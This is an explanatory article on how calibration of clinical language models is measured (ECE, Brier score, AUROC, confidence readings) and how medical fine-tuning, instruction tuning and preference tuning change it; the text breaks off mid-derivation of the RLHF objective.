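# How medical fine-tuning and instruction tuning affect the calibration of clinical language models

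## What calibration means and how a clinical language model is trained

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and generates text by choosing one token after another. Developers turn such a model into a clinical one by training it further on medical papers, examination questions or conversations between doctors and patients. Researchers are testing clinical models on tasks such as summarising records, answering medical questions and supporting diagnosis, but the models still make mistakes. If every answer came with a reliable confidence value, a clinician could check only those with low confidence.

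Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. Each round of training can change confidence and accuracy by different amounts, so it may improve or worsen calibration. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, warn that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have worsened models' estimates of their own uncertainty. Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in the public reports for nine recent model families, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report had included them.

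### Measuring confidence against results

Accuracy is the plain share of correct answers, and confidence plays no part in it. For calibration, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a formal condition:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a model is well calibrated, 80 of 100 answers at confidence 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is a separate property, which describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A model that gave all its right answers a confidence of 0.52 and all its wrong ones 0.51 would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

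To measure either property, an evaluator needs two numbers per question. One is the confidence, which the evaluator computes from the model's token probabilities or asks the model to write out. The other is a mark, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No finite test can check the condition at every value of p, so evaluators sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

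ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total, and accₖ and confₖ are the accuracy and the mean confidence within the bin. An ECE of 0 is perfect. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each confidence pᵢ and its mark yᵢ, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher confidence (p⁺) than a randomly drawn wrong one (p⁻), with ties counting half:

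AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ · P(p⁺ = p⁻)

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense print the formula without the tie term, which makes no difference when every score is distinct. Without that term, however, a model that gave every answer the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5. The term matters a good deal when a model writes out its confidence, because the written values fall on a few round numbers. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports a test in which a model wrote only 8 distinct confidence values for 10,705 answers.

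### Two models with the same accuracy

Two models might each answer the same 100 medical questions and get 65 right. The two-level model gives a confidence of 0.9 on 50 questions, of which it gets 35 right, and 0.6 on the other 50, of which it gets 30 right. The constant model gives a confidence of 0.65 on every question.

The two-level model's answers at 0.9 confidence are 70% correct, a gap of 0.20, and its answers at 0.6 are 60% correct, a gap of 0. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10. The AUROC compares each of the 65 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones, which makes 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35 × 20 = 700 pairs, and the two tie in (35 × 15) + (30 × 20) = 1,125. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.555.

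| | Two-level model | Constant model | Two-level model with 0.9 corrected to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mean confidence | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.2275 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.555 | 0.5 | 0.555 |

The constant model has the better ECE and Brier score, but its confidence scores don't show which answers are more doubtful. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how anyone can produce this result deliberately. Replacing each confidence score with the model's overall accuracy reduces ECE to zero but removes all information about individual cases.

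The Brier score punishes the trick only in part, and a little algebra explains why. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out for confidences that take finitely many values. Suppose a share w of the answers has confidence p, and a fraction q of those answers is correct. Their mean squared error is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Summing over all the values, and writing ȳ for overall accuracy, gives

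Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term, reliability, is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The second term, resolution, is subtracted. It measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the average, so a larger value is better. The third term depends only on overall accuracy. The sum is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245 for the two-level model and 0 − 0 + 0.2275 = 0.2275 for the constant model. The two-level model's confidence does carry some information, but its overconfidence adds eight times as much to the sum as that information subtracts.

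This kind of overconfidence can be corrected, though. Relabeling the 0.9 answers as 0.7 makes the two-level model score better than the constant one. Alves and Vermeersch point out that an order-preserving correction to the scores can fix calibration after training but cannot create discrimination, because the ranking of the answers does not change.

Suppose a clinician has time to check 50 of the 100 answers from each model. With the two-level model, she checks the answers at 0.6, catches 20 errors and misses 15. With the constant model, she may as well pick 50 at random, which catches 17.5 errors on average. Sorting the answers therefore catches only 2.5 more errors per hundred. The danger is that the 0.9 figure implies 5 errors among the unchecked answers when there are 15.

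Which model is more useful depends on how harmful a missed error is. Suppose a check carries a loss of 1 and always catches an error, while a missed error carries a loss of 5. Checking is then worthwhile for any answer whose probability of being right is below 0.8. If the clinician takes the two-level model's figures literally, she skips the answers at 0.9, for a total loss of 125 (50 from checks and 75 from missed errors). With the constant model, which reports 0.65 for every answer, she checks everything, which misses no errors but saves no work, for a loss of 100. If a missed error instead carries a loss of 3, the threshold falls to about 0.67. The two-level model's total is then 95 (50 + 45), and the constant model's is still 100. Relying on the two-level model is therefore slightly better than checking everything when a missed error carries a loss of 3, but worse when it carries a loss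 of 5. If its 0.9 is corrected to 0.7, it does at least as well as the constant model in both cases.

Calibration and discrimination also diverge in real systems. Alves and Vermeersch compared several ways of scoring a 2-billion-parameter general model's answers, almost all to reading-comprehension questions. The model's written confidence had an ECE of 0.07 but ranked answers barely better than chance. A small classifier reading the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22 but an AUROC of about 0.88, and it allowed the most answers to skip review at high accuracy targets. The comparison covered only one model and no medical data, but *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports a similar divergence on questions about clinical images, where the score that discriminated best overall was among the worst calibrated on several models.

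A probability cut-off chosen for one model does not carry over to another. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 "decision models", which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of free text. Among answers with a probability of 0.90 or more, two of the models, JEV and Solar Decide, had similar average probabilities (0.982 and 0.979), but JEV was right 98.3% of the time and Solar Decide 89.2%. A clinic that accepted all answers at or above 0.90 would get about six times as many errors per accepted answer with Solar Decide as with JEV.

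### The overconfidence gap

ECE ignores direction: a model that is too timid scores as badly as one that is too bold. The overconfidence gap keeps the sign:

gap = mean confidence − accuracy

The gap is +0.10 for the two-level model and 0 for the constant one. Its absolute value never exceeds ECE, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the gap can be small even when the model is poorly calibrated. For example, a model that gives half its answers at 0.9 confidence and half at 0.5, with 70% of each group correct, has a gap of 0 and an ECE of 0.20.

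The gap is useful for following a model through training because its changes simply subtract:

change in gap = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy with a mean confidence of 0.62, and a stage of training raises its accuracy to 70%. If confidence rises to 0.72, the gap between confidence and accuracy is still 0.02. If it rises to 0.85, the gap grows to 0.15. If it stays at 0.62, the model becomes underconfident by 0.08. A stage pushes a model towards overconfidence only if confidence rises relative to accuracy. This can happen when confidence stays the same and accuracy falls, so a wider gap after medical training could just mean that the model got worse at answering the questions. The gap alone doesn't show which of the two changed, so a study needs to report both accuracy and mean confidence.

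A model's accuracy can also improve during a training run while its probabilities get worse. Guo and colleagues found this in an image classifier. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss on the test images (a penalty that grows as the probability given to the right answer falls) got worse.

### From base model to clinical model

Pretraining comes first. Developers feed the network trillions of tokens of general text and adjust its weights to maximise

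Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

the log-probability of each token given those before it. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little or no practice in following requests. This objective favours honest probabilities. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that log loss is lowest, in expectation, only when the predicted distribution matches the true one. The guarantee weakens on a small training set that the model sees repeatedly. Once a network gets nearly all the training examples right, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in them.

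The next stage is instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as the likelihood of the answer's tokens given the request. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, but the target is much narrower.

Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of answers rather than on example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the compared pairs without a reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes RLVR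 as using a rule to compare the output with a reference answer and set the reward.

The change of objective matters for calibration. Suppose that on one kind of question, option A is right 70% of the time and option B the other 30%, with nothing in the wording to tell the cases apart. A model that maximises log-likelihood does best by giving A a probability of 0.7. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and picks A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. A reward for correctness alone therefore favours certainty even where the evidence supports only 70%. Actual training runs may stop well short of that limit, and how far they go has to be measured.

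In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the Allen Institute for AI's open model family of the same name. The stages were pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion more, an extension to longer texts, instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR, in that order. They released the model after each stage, so outside researchers can compare matched pairs, meaning two models that differ by one training stage and share everything before it. They note that Qwen 3 32B has no public base version, so researchers can't compare its base model with later versions.

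A base model may already have been trained on instruction data. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately included it in midtraining. The order of training stages also varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, went through supervised tuning, reinforcement learning, and then both again.

Medical training adds two more stages. Continued pretraining applies the next-token objective to medical text, and medical fine-tuning applies the instruction-tuning objective to medical questions or dialogues. Developers slot them in at quite different points:

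- Meditron continues pretraining on medical text from the Llama-2 base models, and *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) uses those base models as its comparison.
- BioMistral also continues pretraining on medical papers, but Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024), in *BioMistral*, started from a model that had already had instruction tuning.
- *HuaTuo* (2023) describes a LLaMA base model tuned directly on medical instructions.
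- ChatDoctor took a longer route, according to *ChatDoctor* (2023): a LLaMA base, then 52,000 general instructions, then 100,000 conversations between patients and physicians.
- *Qilin-Med* (2023) sets out a full medical sequence of continued pretraining, supervised tuning and DPO, starting from a Chinese general model.
- Baichuan-M1 has no general parent at all, because its developers, in *Baichuan-M1* (2025), trained it from scratch on 20 trillion tokens with a medical emphasis.

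These training histories limit what a comparison between models can show. ChatDoctor differs from LLaMA by two training stages. HuaTuo differs from LLaMA by only one, but that stage taught the model both to follow instructions and to answer medical questions, so the comparison can't show which of the two changed its confidence. A model's name doesn't reliably indicate how it was trained, either. *PMC-LLaMA* (2023) describes LLaMA-2 as instruction-tuned, while the Meditron developers use the same name for base models.

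### The standard question sets

Most measurements in this field use four question sets, whose contents and sizes Labrak and colleagues describe. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, with four or five options each and a test set of 1,273. MedMCQA has more than 193,000 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Its test answers are not public, so evaluators typically use its 4,183 validation questions. PubMedQA has 1,000 expert-labelled research questions, each to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" given the abstract of a paper. MMLU is a general examination in 57 subjects, and Labrak and colleagues use 1,089 questions from six of them: clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine.

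Some of these sets are small enough to distort ECE. Medical genetics in MMLU has 100 questions. If they are spread evenly over ten bins, the measured accuracy of a bin whose true accuracy is 0.70 will be off by about 0.11 on average by chance, so a perfectly calibrated model would look miscalibrated. With MedQA's 1,273 questions, the average error is about 0.03.

High accuracy distorts ECE in the other direction. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when most answers are right, uniformly high confidence yields a deceptively low ECE. The best models are now in that range on MedQA: Freyer and colleagues measured 96.86% for GPT-6.1 Sol. If a model with that accuracy gave every answer a confidence of 0.97, its ECE would be about 0.001, but its confidence scores would not distinguish its 40 errors from its correct answers. Most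 of the open medical models whose training history is public score far lower (BioMistral 7B gets 44.4% on the four-option version with three worked examples), so uniformly high confidence would give them a large ECE.

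## How a model's confidence is read, and how the reading changes the result

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, but it has no single number for its confidence in an answer, so an evaluator has to derive one. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 ways to do this on medical diagnosis. Sixteen need token probabilities or other internal values, which some companies don't release for their models. The other 11 need only the text of the answers. The table lists the main readings. A "pass" is one run of the network over a piece of text, and K is the number of repeated samples.

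| Reading | What the evaluator computes | Needs token probabilities | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-letter probability | Probability of "A", "B" and so on as the next token | Yes | One pass |
| Answer-text log-likelihood | Sum or mean of the log-probabilities of each option's tokens | Yes | One pass per option |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when a prompt asks if a proposed answer is right | Yes, unless sampled | One extra pass, or K |
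| Stated confidence | The number the model writes | No | A few extra tokens |
| Sample consistency | Share of K answers that agree | No | K full answers |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of K answers over different meanings | Not in its discrete form | K full answers, plus comparisons between them |

### The option letter

For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator shows the model the question and its lettered options, ends the prompt at "Answer:", and takes the score z that the model gives to each letter as the next token. The option probability of A is then

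c(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

and the largest of the four values is the model's confidence in its answer.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated in this format, and even better calibrated when the prompt included a few worked examples. They stress that the model must see the options before it answers. Otherwise it divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

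Even this simple reading can give different confidences for the same output. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to A, 0.20 in total to the other three letters, and the remaining 0.20 to tokens that aren't option letters. The formula above gives a confidence of 0.75 because it rescales the four letters' probabilities to sum to 1. An evaluator who uses the raw token probability gets 0.60.

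Letter codes don't work with some models. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, first tried them when they asked BioMistral to sort sentences into five classes. In five of the nine set-ups with usable results, the model chose the same class for every sentence. They couldn't tell whether the cause was the prompts, a bias towards certain letters or something else, and they switched to scoring the text of the labels.

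### The answer text

To score answer text, the evaluator appends each candidate answer to the prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a candidate ℓ with tokens w₁ to w_T, the summed score is

s(ℓ) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | prompt, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

and the per-token score is s(ℓ) / T. In both cases, a softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. Every extra token makes the summed score lower, so long answers are at a disadvantage, and dividing by T is a common way to compensate. Rasmussen and Qin point out that only the summed version has a clear meaning as a probability. It is the model's own distribution over the candidate strings, while the per-token version is a heuristic.

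Summed and per-token scoring can give different answers as well as different confidences. Suppose a three-token option has a summed score of −3.0 and a five-token option has a summed score of −4.0. Summed scoring picks the shorter option with a confidence of 0.73. Dividing by length gives per-token scores of −1.0 and −0.8, so per-token scoring picks the longer option with a confidence of 0.55.

When the model writes a free-text answer, there are no candidates to compare, so the evaluator has to reduce the probabilities of the answer's tokens to one number. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the standard method, which is to multiply them. Averaging them instead can hide a low-probability token in a long medical term. Ren and colleagues give the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model splits into five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a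 very low probability, but the rest had high probabilities once it was in place, and the average was 0.754. To illustrate with made-up values, if the first token had a probability of 0.2 and the other four had 0.95 each, the average would be 0.80 and the product 0.16.

### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True). The evaluator shows the model a question x and a proposed answer ŷ, asks whether the answer is true or false, and computes

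P(True) = P("True" | x, ŷ, prompt)

Some evaluators instead ask K times and count how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) treats these as separate methods. P(True) works for free text, but the proposed answer usually comes from the same model, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible. P(True) was well calibrated with worked examples in the prompt and less so without them. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

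Stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain and the only one that an ordinary chat user sees. The model responds to a prompt by writing a number as text, usually from 0 to 100. This number need not match the token probabilities. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, which tests recent commercial models on medical questions, warns that each model expresses certainty in its own way. A difference between two model families may therefore partly reflect how they express confidence.

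### Agreement among repeated samples

An evaluator can also have the model answer the same question K times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of answers that match the most common one as its confidence. In an early medical use of this method, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* drew 41 answers per MedQA question from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and withheld the most common answer when too few of the 41 agreed. Withholding answers to 45% of the questions raised accuracy on the rest to as much as 82.5%.

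Free text complicates the counting, because two answers can differ in wording and mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this in three steps:

1. Draw ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each one implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller entailment model.
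3. Compute the entropy over the clusters, SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the probability of cluster C. The discrete version uses the share of the answers that fall in C.

If seven of ten answers mean pulmonary embolism and three mean pneumonia, the agreement is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.61. If the other three each name a different disease, agreement is still 0.7 but entropy rises to 0.94. Entropy isn't a probability, so an evaluator has to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 before computing ECE, and the conversion affects the result. The clustering also adds computation, because ten answers make 45 pairs, each of which may need a check in both directions. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites this added computation as a reason to use plain agreement instead.

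Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. One of the five datasets covered the life sciences. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, which seems a serious weakness in medicine. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only a fever, which could plausibly be flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model biased towards common diseases answers "flu" repeatedly, and the agreement looks like certainty. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports similar overconfidence in o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models, measured by both agreement and entropy, despite their low accuracy on a set of clinical problems.

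### Comparisons on medical questions

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison of option probability and stated confidence in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They tested nine general models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on 2,522 MedQA questions. A single prompt asked for both the answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, so the two measures refer to the same answers. They used the letter's probability without rescaling it. They left out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces didn't provide token probabilities at the time.

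The models usually stated a confidence between 90 and 100, in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o (the abstract gives 0.52 to 0.68). The AUROC of option probability was higher for every model, at 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.87 for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.1-70b, the best cut-off on stated confidence accepted 72% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, compared with 9.6% and 66% for the best cut-off on option probability. The researchers chose these cut-offs on the same questions they used to evaluate them, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse.

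Option probability's advantage in calibration is less uniform. It had the lower Brier score for all nine models, but the gap for GPT-4o was small (0.09 against 0.10). On adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE whose bins adjust to where the answers fall, stated confidence sometimes did better for the larger models. Both readings were overconfident overall.

Option probability suits multiple-choice questions because the answer is a single token. Savage and colleagues had earlier compared confidence measures on open-ended clinical questions, using four general models, though Ren and colleagues fault that comparison for covering only a few older methods. Sample consistency, with 15 answers per question, mostly discriminated better than token probabilities or stated confidence, but its calibration depended on how the researchers measured agreement among the answers. When GPT-4 counted the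 matching answers, AUROC was 0.66 to 0.74 and calibration was fairly good. When the researchers compared the answers using sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.68 to 0.79, but calibration was poor because nearly all similarity values fell between 0.8 and 1.0.

This order doesn't hold for every dataset. Ren and colleagues turned three medical datasets into open-ended diagnosis tasks of about 170 to 230 cases each. Stated confidence and related methods best separated correct from incorrect answers on two of them, while sample consistency did best on the third, from MedQA. With Llama 3.1, an entropy computed from token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.766 on the MedQA cases but 0.501, no better than guessing, on the synthetic patients in DDXPlus.

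Results on patient records were still worse. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) had Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B estimate the probability of three conditions in 660 hospital patients. For Mistral and sepsis, ECE was 0.07 with option probabilities and 0.27 with stated ones. But the option probabilities all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, and the average AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance, for both readings. A method that gives every patient about 33% will look well calibrated for a condition that 43% have, and poorly calibrated for heart failure, which 11% have. Mistral's ECE for heart failure was 0.21. Stated probabilities were also unstable. Adding the patient's sex to the record changed Llama's ECE for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01.

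### Summed and per-token scores reverse a ranking

These comparisons hold the model fixed and vary how its confidence is read. Rasmussen and Qin asked whether changing the reading can also change which of two models looks better calibrated. They compared BioMistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a general instruction-tuned model, on labelling 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. They ran each model with two prompts at three levels of numerical precision, giving six matched conditions, and scored the text of the labels in both ways. The table shows the averages over the six conditions, calculated from their published figures.

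| | BioMistral, summed | BioMistral, per token | Instruct, summed | Instruct, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ECE | 0.097 | 0.290 | 0.237 | 0.096 |
| Log loss | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.84 | 1.02 |

Under summed scoring, BioMistral's ECE is less than half the Instruct model's, but under per-token scoring it is three times the Instruct model's. The ranking reverses in all six conditions, while accuracy never changes by more than 1.4 percentage points. The ranking also reverses on log loss and the Brier score, so the choice of bins isn't the cause.

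The likely explanation is that dividing by label length acts roughly like temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number T before the softmax. If every label had four tokens, per-token scoring would be exactly temperature scaling with T = 4. It would keep the labels in the same order and pull their probabilities closer together.

This can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each be right 70% of the time when choosing between two four-token labels. The labels' summed scores always differ by 4 in the sharp model and by 1.2 in the mild one.

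| | Confidence, summed | Gap to accuracy | Confidence, per token | Gap to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp model | 0.98 | +0.28 | 0.73 | +0.03 |
| Mild model | 0.77 | +0.07 | 0.57 | −0.13 |

Division by four corrects most of the sharp model's overconfidence and makes the mild model underconfident. Neither model has changed a single answer.

The real labels have three to five tokens, so per-token scoring only approximates a change in temperature, and the unequal divisors can change which label scores highest. The temperatures that Rasmussen and Qin fitted under summed scoring are compatible with this explanation, but they fitted none under per-token scoring. The reversal might therefore disappear if each model had its own temperature for each scoring rule.

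Rasmussen and Qin call their results exploratory, and they list several other problems:

- The models have no shared parent. BioMistral comes from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and the Instruct model comes from the v0.3 base. Neither ranking measures what medical pretraining does to calibration.
- They ran the Instruct model without its chat template, the markup it was trained to expect, which may affect calibration in its own right.
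- They selected both prompts with an automated search that used 100 examples from the test set. The search scored candidates on BioMistral alone, with a preliminary scorer that could drop the first token of a label.
- They computed no confidence intervals for ECE, and they tested only one task.

The prompt also changed which model was more accurate. The Instruct model was about 6 points more accurate than BioMistral with one prompt and about 3 to 4 points less accurate with the other.

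These problems weaken any conclusion about the two models much more than they weaken the conclusion about scoring. The reversal occurs within the same models, prompts and sentences, so differences in ancestry can't explain it. If a paper can report only one of the two readings, the summed one is preferable because it reflects the distribution the model actually assigns. But both are in common use, and a reader who sees only "ECE 0.10" can't tell which reading produced it.

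### Base and tuned models under different readings

The same difficulty arises when researchers try to measure the effect of a stage of training. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) compared seven open base models with their tuned versions on five task sets, one of which was MedMCQA. The models included members of the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. They are now old, but each base model is much more closely related to its tuned version than BioMistral is to Instruct-v0.3.

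They read the model's confidence in three ways: from the summed score of the answer text, the score of its least likely token, and the score of the option letter. The second was meant for nearly identical options, such as four masses that differ only in the exponent. They also used two measures of error, ECE and static calibration error. ECE usually covers only the confidence in the chosen answer, whereas static calibration error covers the probabilities of all the options, right or wrong, and averages the gaps.

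With summed scores, ECE fell after tuning in some cases, including OLMo-7B and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Static calibration error rose or barely changed in those cases, and Oh and Hwang describe a consistent rise in it under this reading. With the least-likely-token reading, static calibration error fell by 1% to 6% for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on two of the task sets. When they read confidence from the option letter and measured static calibration error, tuning made calibration worse for every model on every task, including MedMCQA.

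Oh and Hwang regard that combination as the strictest because answer letters share no wording and the measure covers every option. That is a fair reason to use it, but it doesn't make the other results wrong. The summed reading and ECE describe the calibration of a system that scores answer text and reports only its top choice. Oh and Hwang also present their results mainly as percentage changes, and a large percentage rise from a small starting error may matter little in practice.

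### Differences in accuracy

Two models can be hard to compare even when their confidence is read the same way and scored with the same metric, because ECE and the Brier score also depend on accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models that give every answer the same confidence.

If a model reports a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, it has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33 at 60% accuracy, compared with 0.10 and 0.17 at 80% accuracy.

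To remove this effect, the researchers reweighted the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matched the other's. When they measured stated confidence, this reweighting reversed the ECE ranking in up to 53% of their comparisons between small and large models. None of their five datasets was specifically medical.

The reweighted ECE is useful for finding out whether a stage of training changed how a model assigns confidence to right and wrong answers, apart from making it right more often. A clinician deciding whether to trust a confidence of 0.8 needs the ordinary ECE. For example, a model that gives every answer 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its results to 60% accuracy gives an ECE of 0.20. A study of medical fine-tuning should ideally report both versions of ECE.

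### What a paper must disclose

A calibration ranking is hard to trust unless the paper gives the following:

- The reading, in enough detail to repeat it. For option letters, this includes whether the probabilities were rescaled over the options. For answer text, Rasmussen and Qin recommend reporting at least the summed and the per-token scores, and saying which conclusions hold under both.
- For repeated samples, the number of answers, the sampling temperature and the rule for deciding that two answers agree.
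- The full prompt, the number of worked examples, whether the chat template was on, and which data the researchers used to choose the prompt.
- The metric and its bins. Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Rasmussen and Qin used 15 of equal width. The paper should also specify whether the metric covers only the chosen answer or every option.
- Accuracy, mean confidence and a measure of discrimination for each model, with intervals. Without them, Gao and colleagues' ECE of 0.07 would pass for a good result.
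- Any temperature or other correction, and whether the researchers fitted it separately for each model and reading.
- The exact version of each model and its parent, so that readers can tell whether the two are a matched pair.

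## What instruction tuning and preference tuning do to a general model's confidence

Base models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the chat models built from them tend to be overconfident. The best-known early example is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, the model's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training (all training after pretraining) to 0.074 afterward. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit that report with first observing the effect.

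A tuned model can still be far better calibrated than an older one. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Among answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were correct. The two models differ in much more than one stage of training, so the comparison can't show how tuning affected either model's calibration.

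### Why next-token training favours calibration

Pretraining minimises log loss. Suppose that on some kind of question, option j is correct with frequency qⱼ and the model gives it probability pⱼ. The expected log loss is

−Σ qⱼ log pⱼ = −Σ qⱼ log qⱼ + Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ)

The first term on the right depends only on the questions, so the model can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when every pⱼ equals qⱼ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies.

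For example, a model might assign 0.7 confidence to its answers on yes-or-no questions when only 60% of them are right. Its expected log loss would be 0.696, compared with 0.673 if its confidence were 0.6. At 0.98 confidence, the loss would be 1.58, so log loss penalizes extreme overconfidence heavily.

This describes a perfect predictor, and real networks are far from perfect. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that a weaker condition is enough. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain simple kind, such as slightly reducing its confidence whenever it is 70%, would lower its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. When the answer is free text, the model must also be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it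 is to give each possible answer.

They tested this on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, using four question sets. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that had the most common meaning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Chat versions were not reliably calibrated.

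The argument also applies only if the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining data, as Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge. That is doubtful for specialised clinical questions. If a type of question is rare, miscalibration on it adds little to the total loss, so training may not remove it.

### What preference tuning optimises instead

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training then looks for the model π that maximises

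E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over answers drawn from π. The reference model π_ref is the model before preference tuning, usually one that has already had instruction tuning. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from it.

The best π has a simple form. Define

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

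β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

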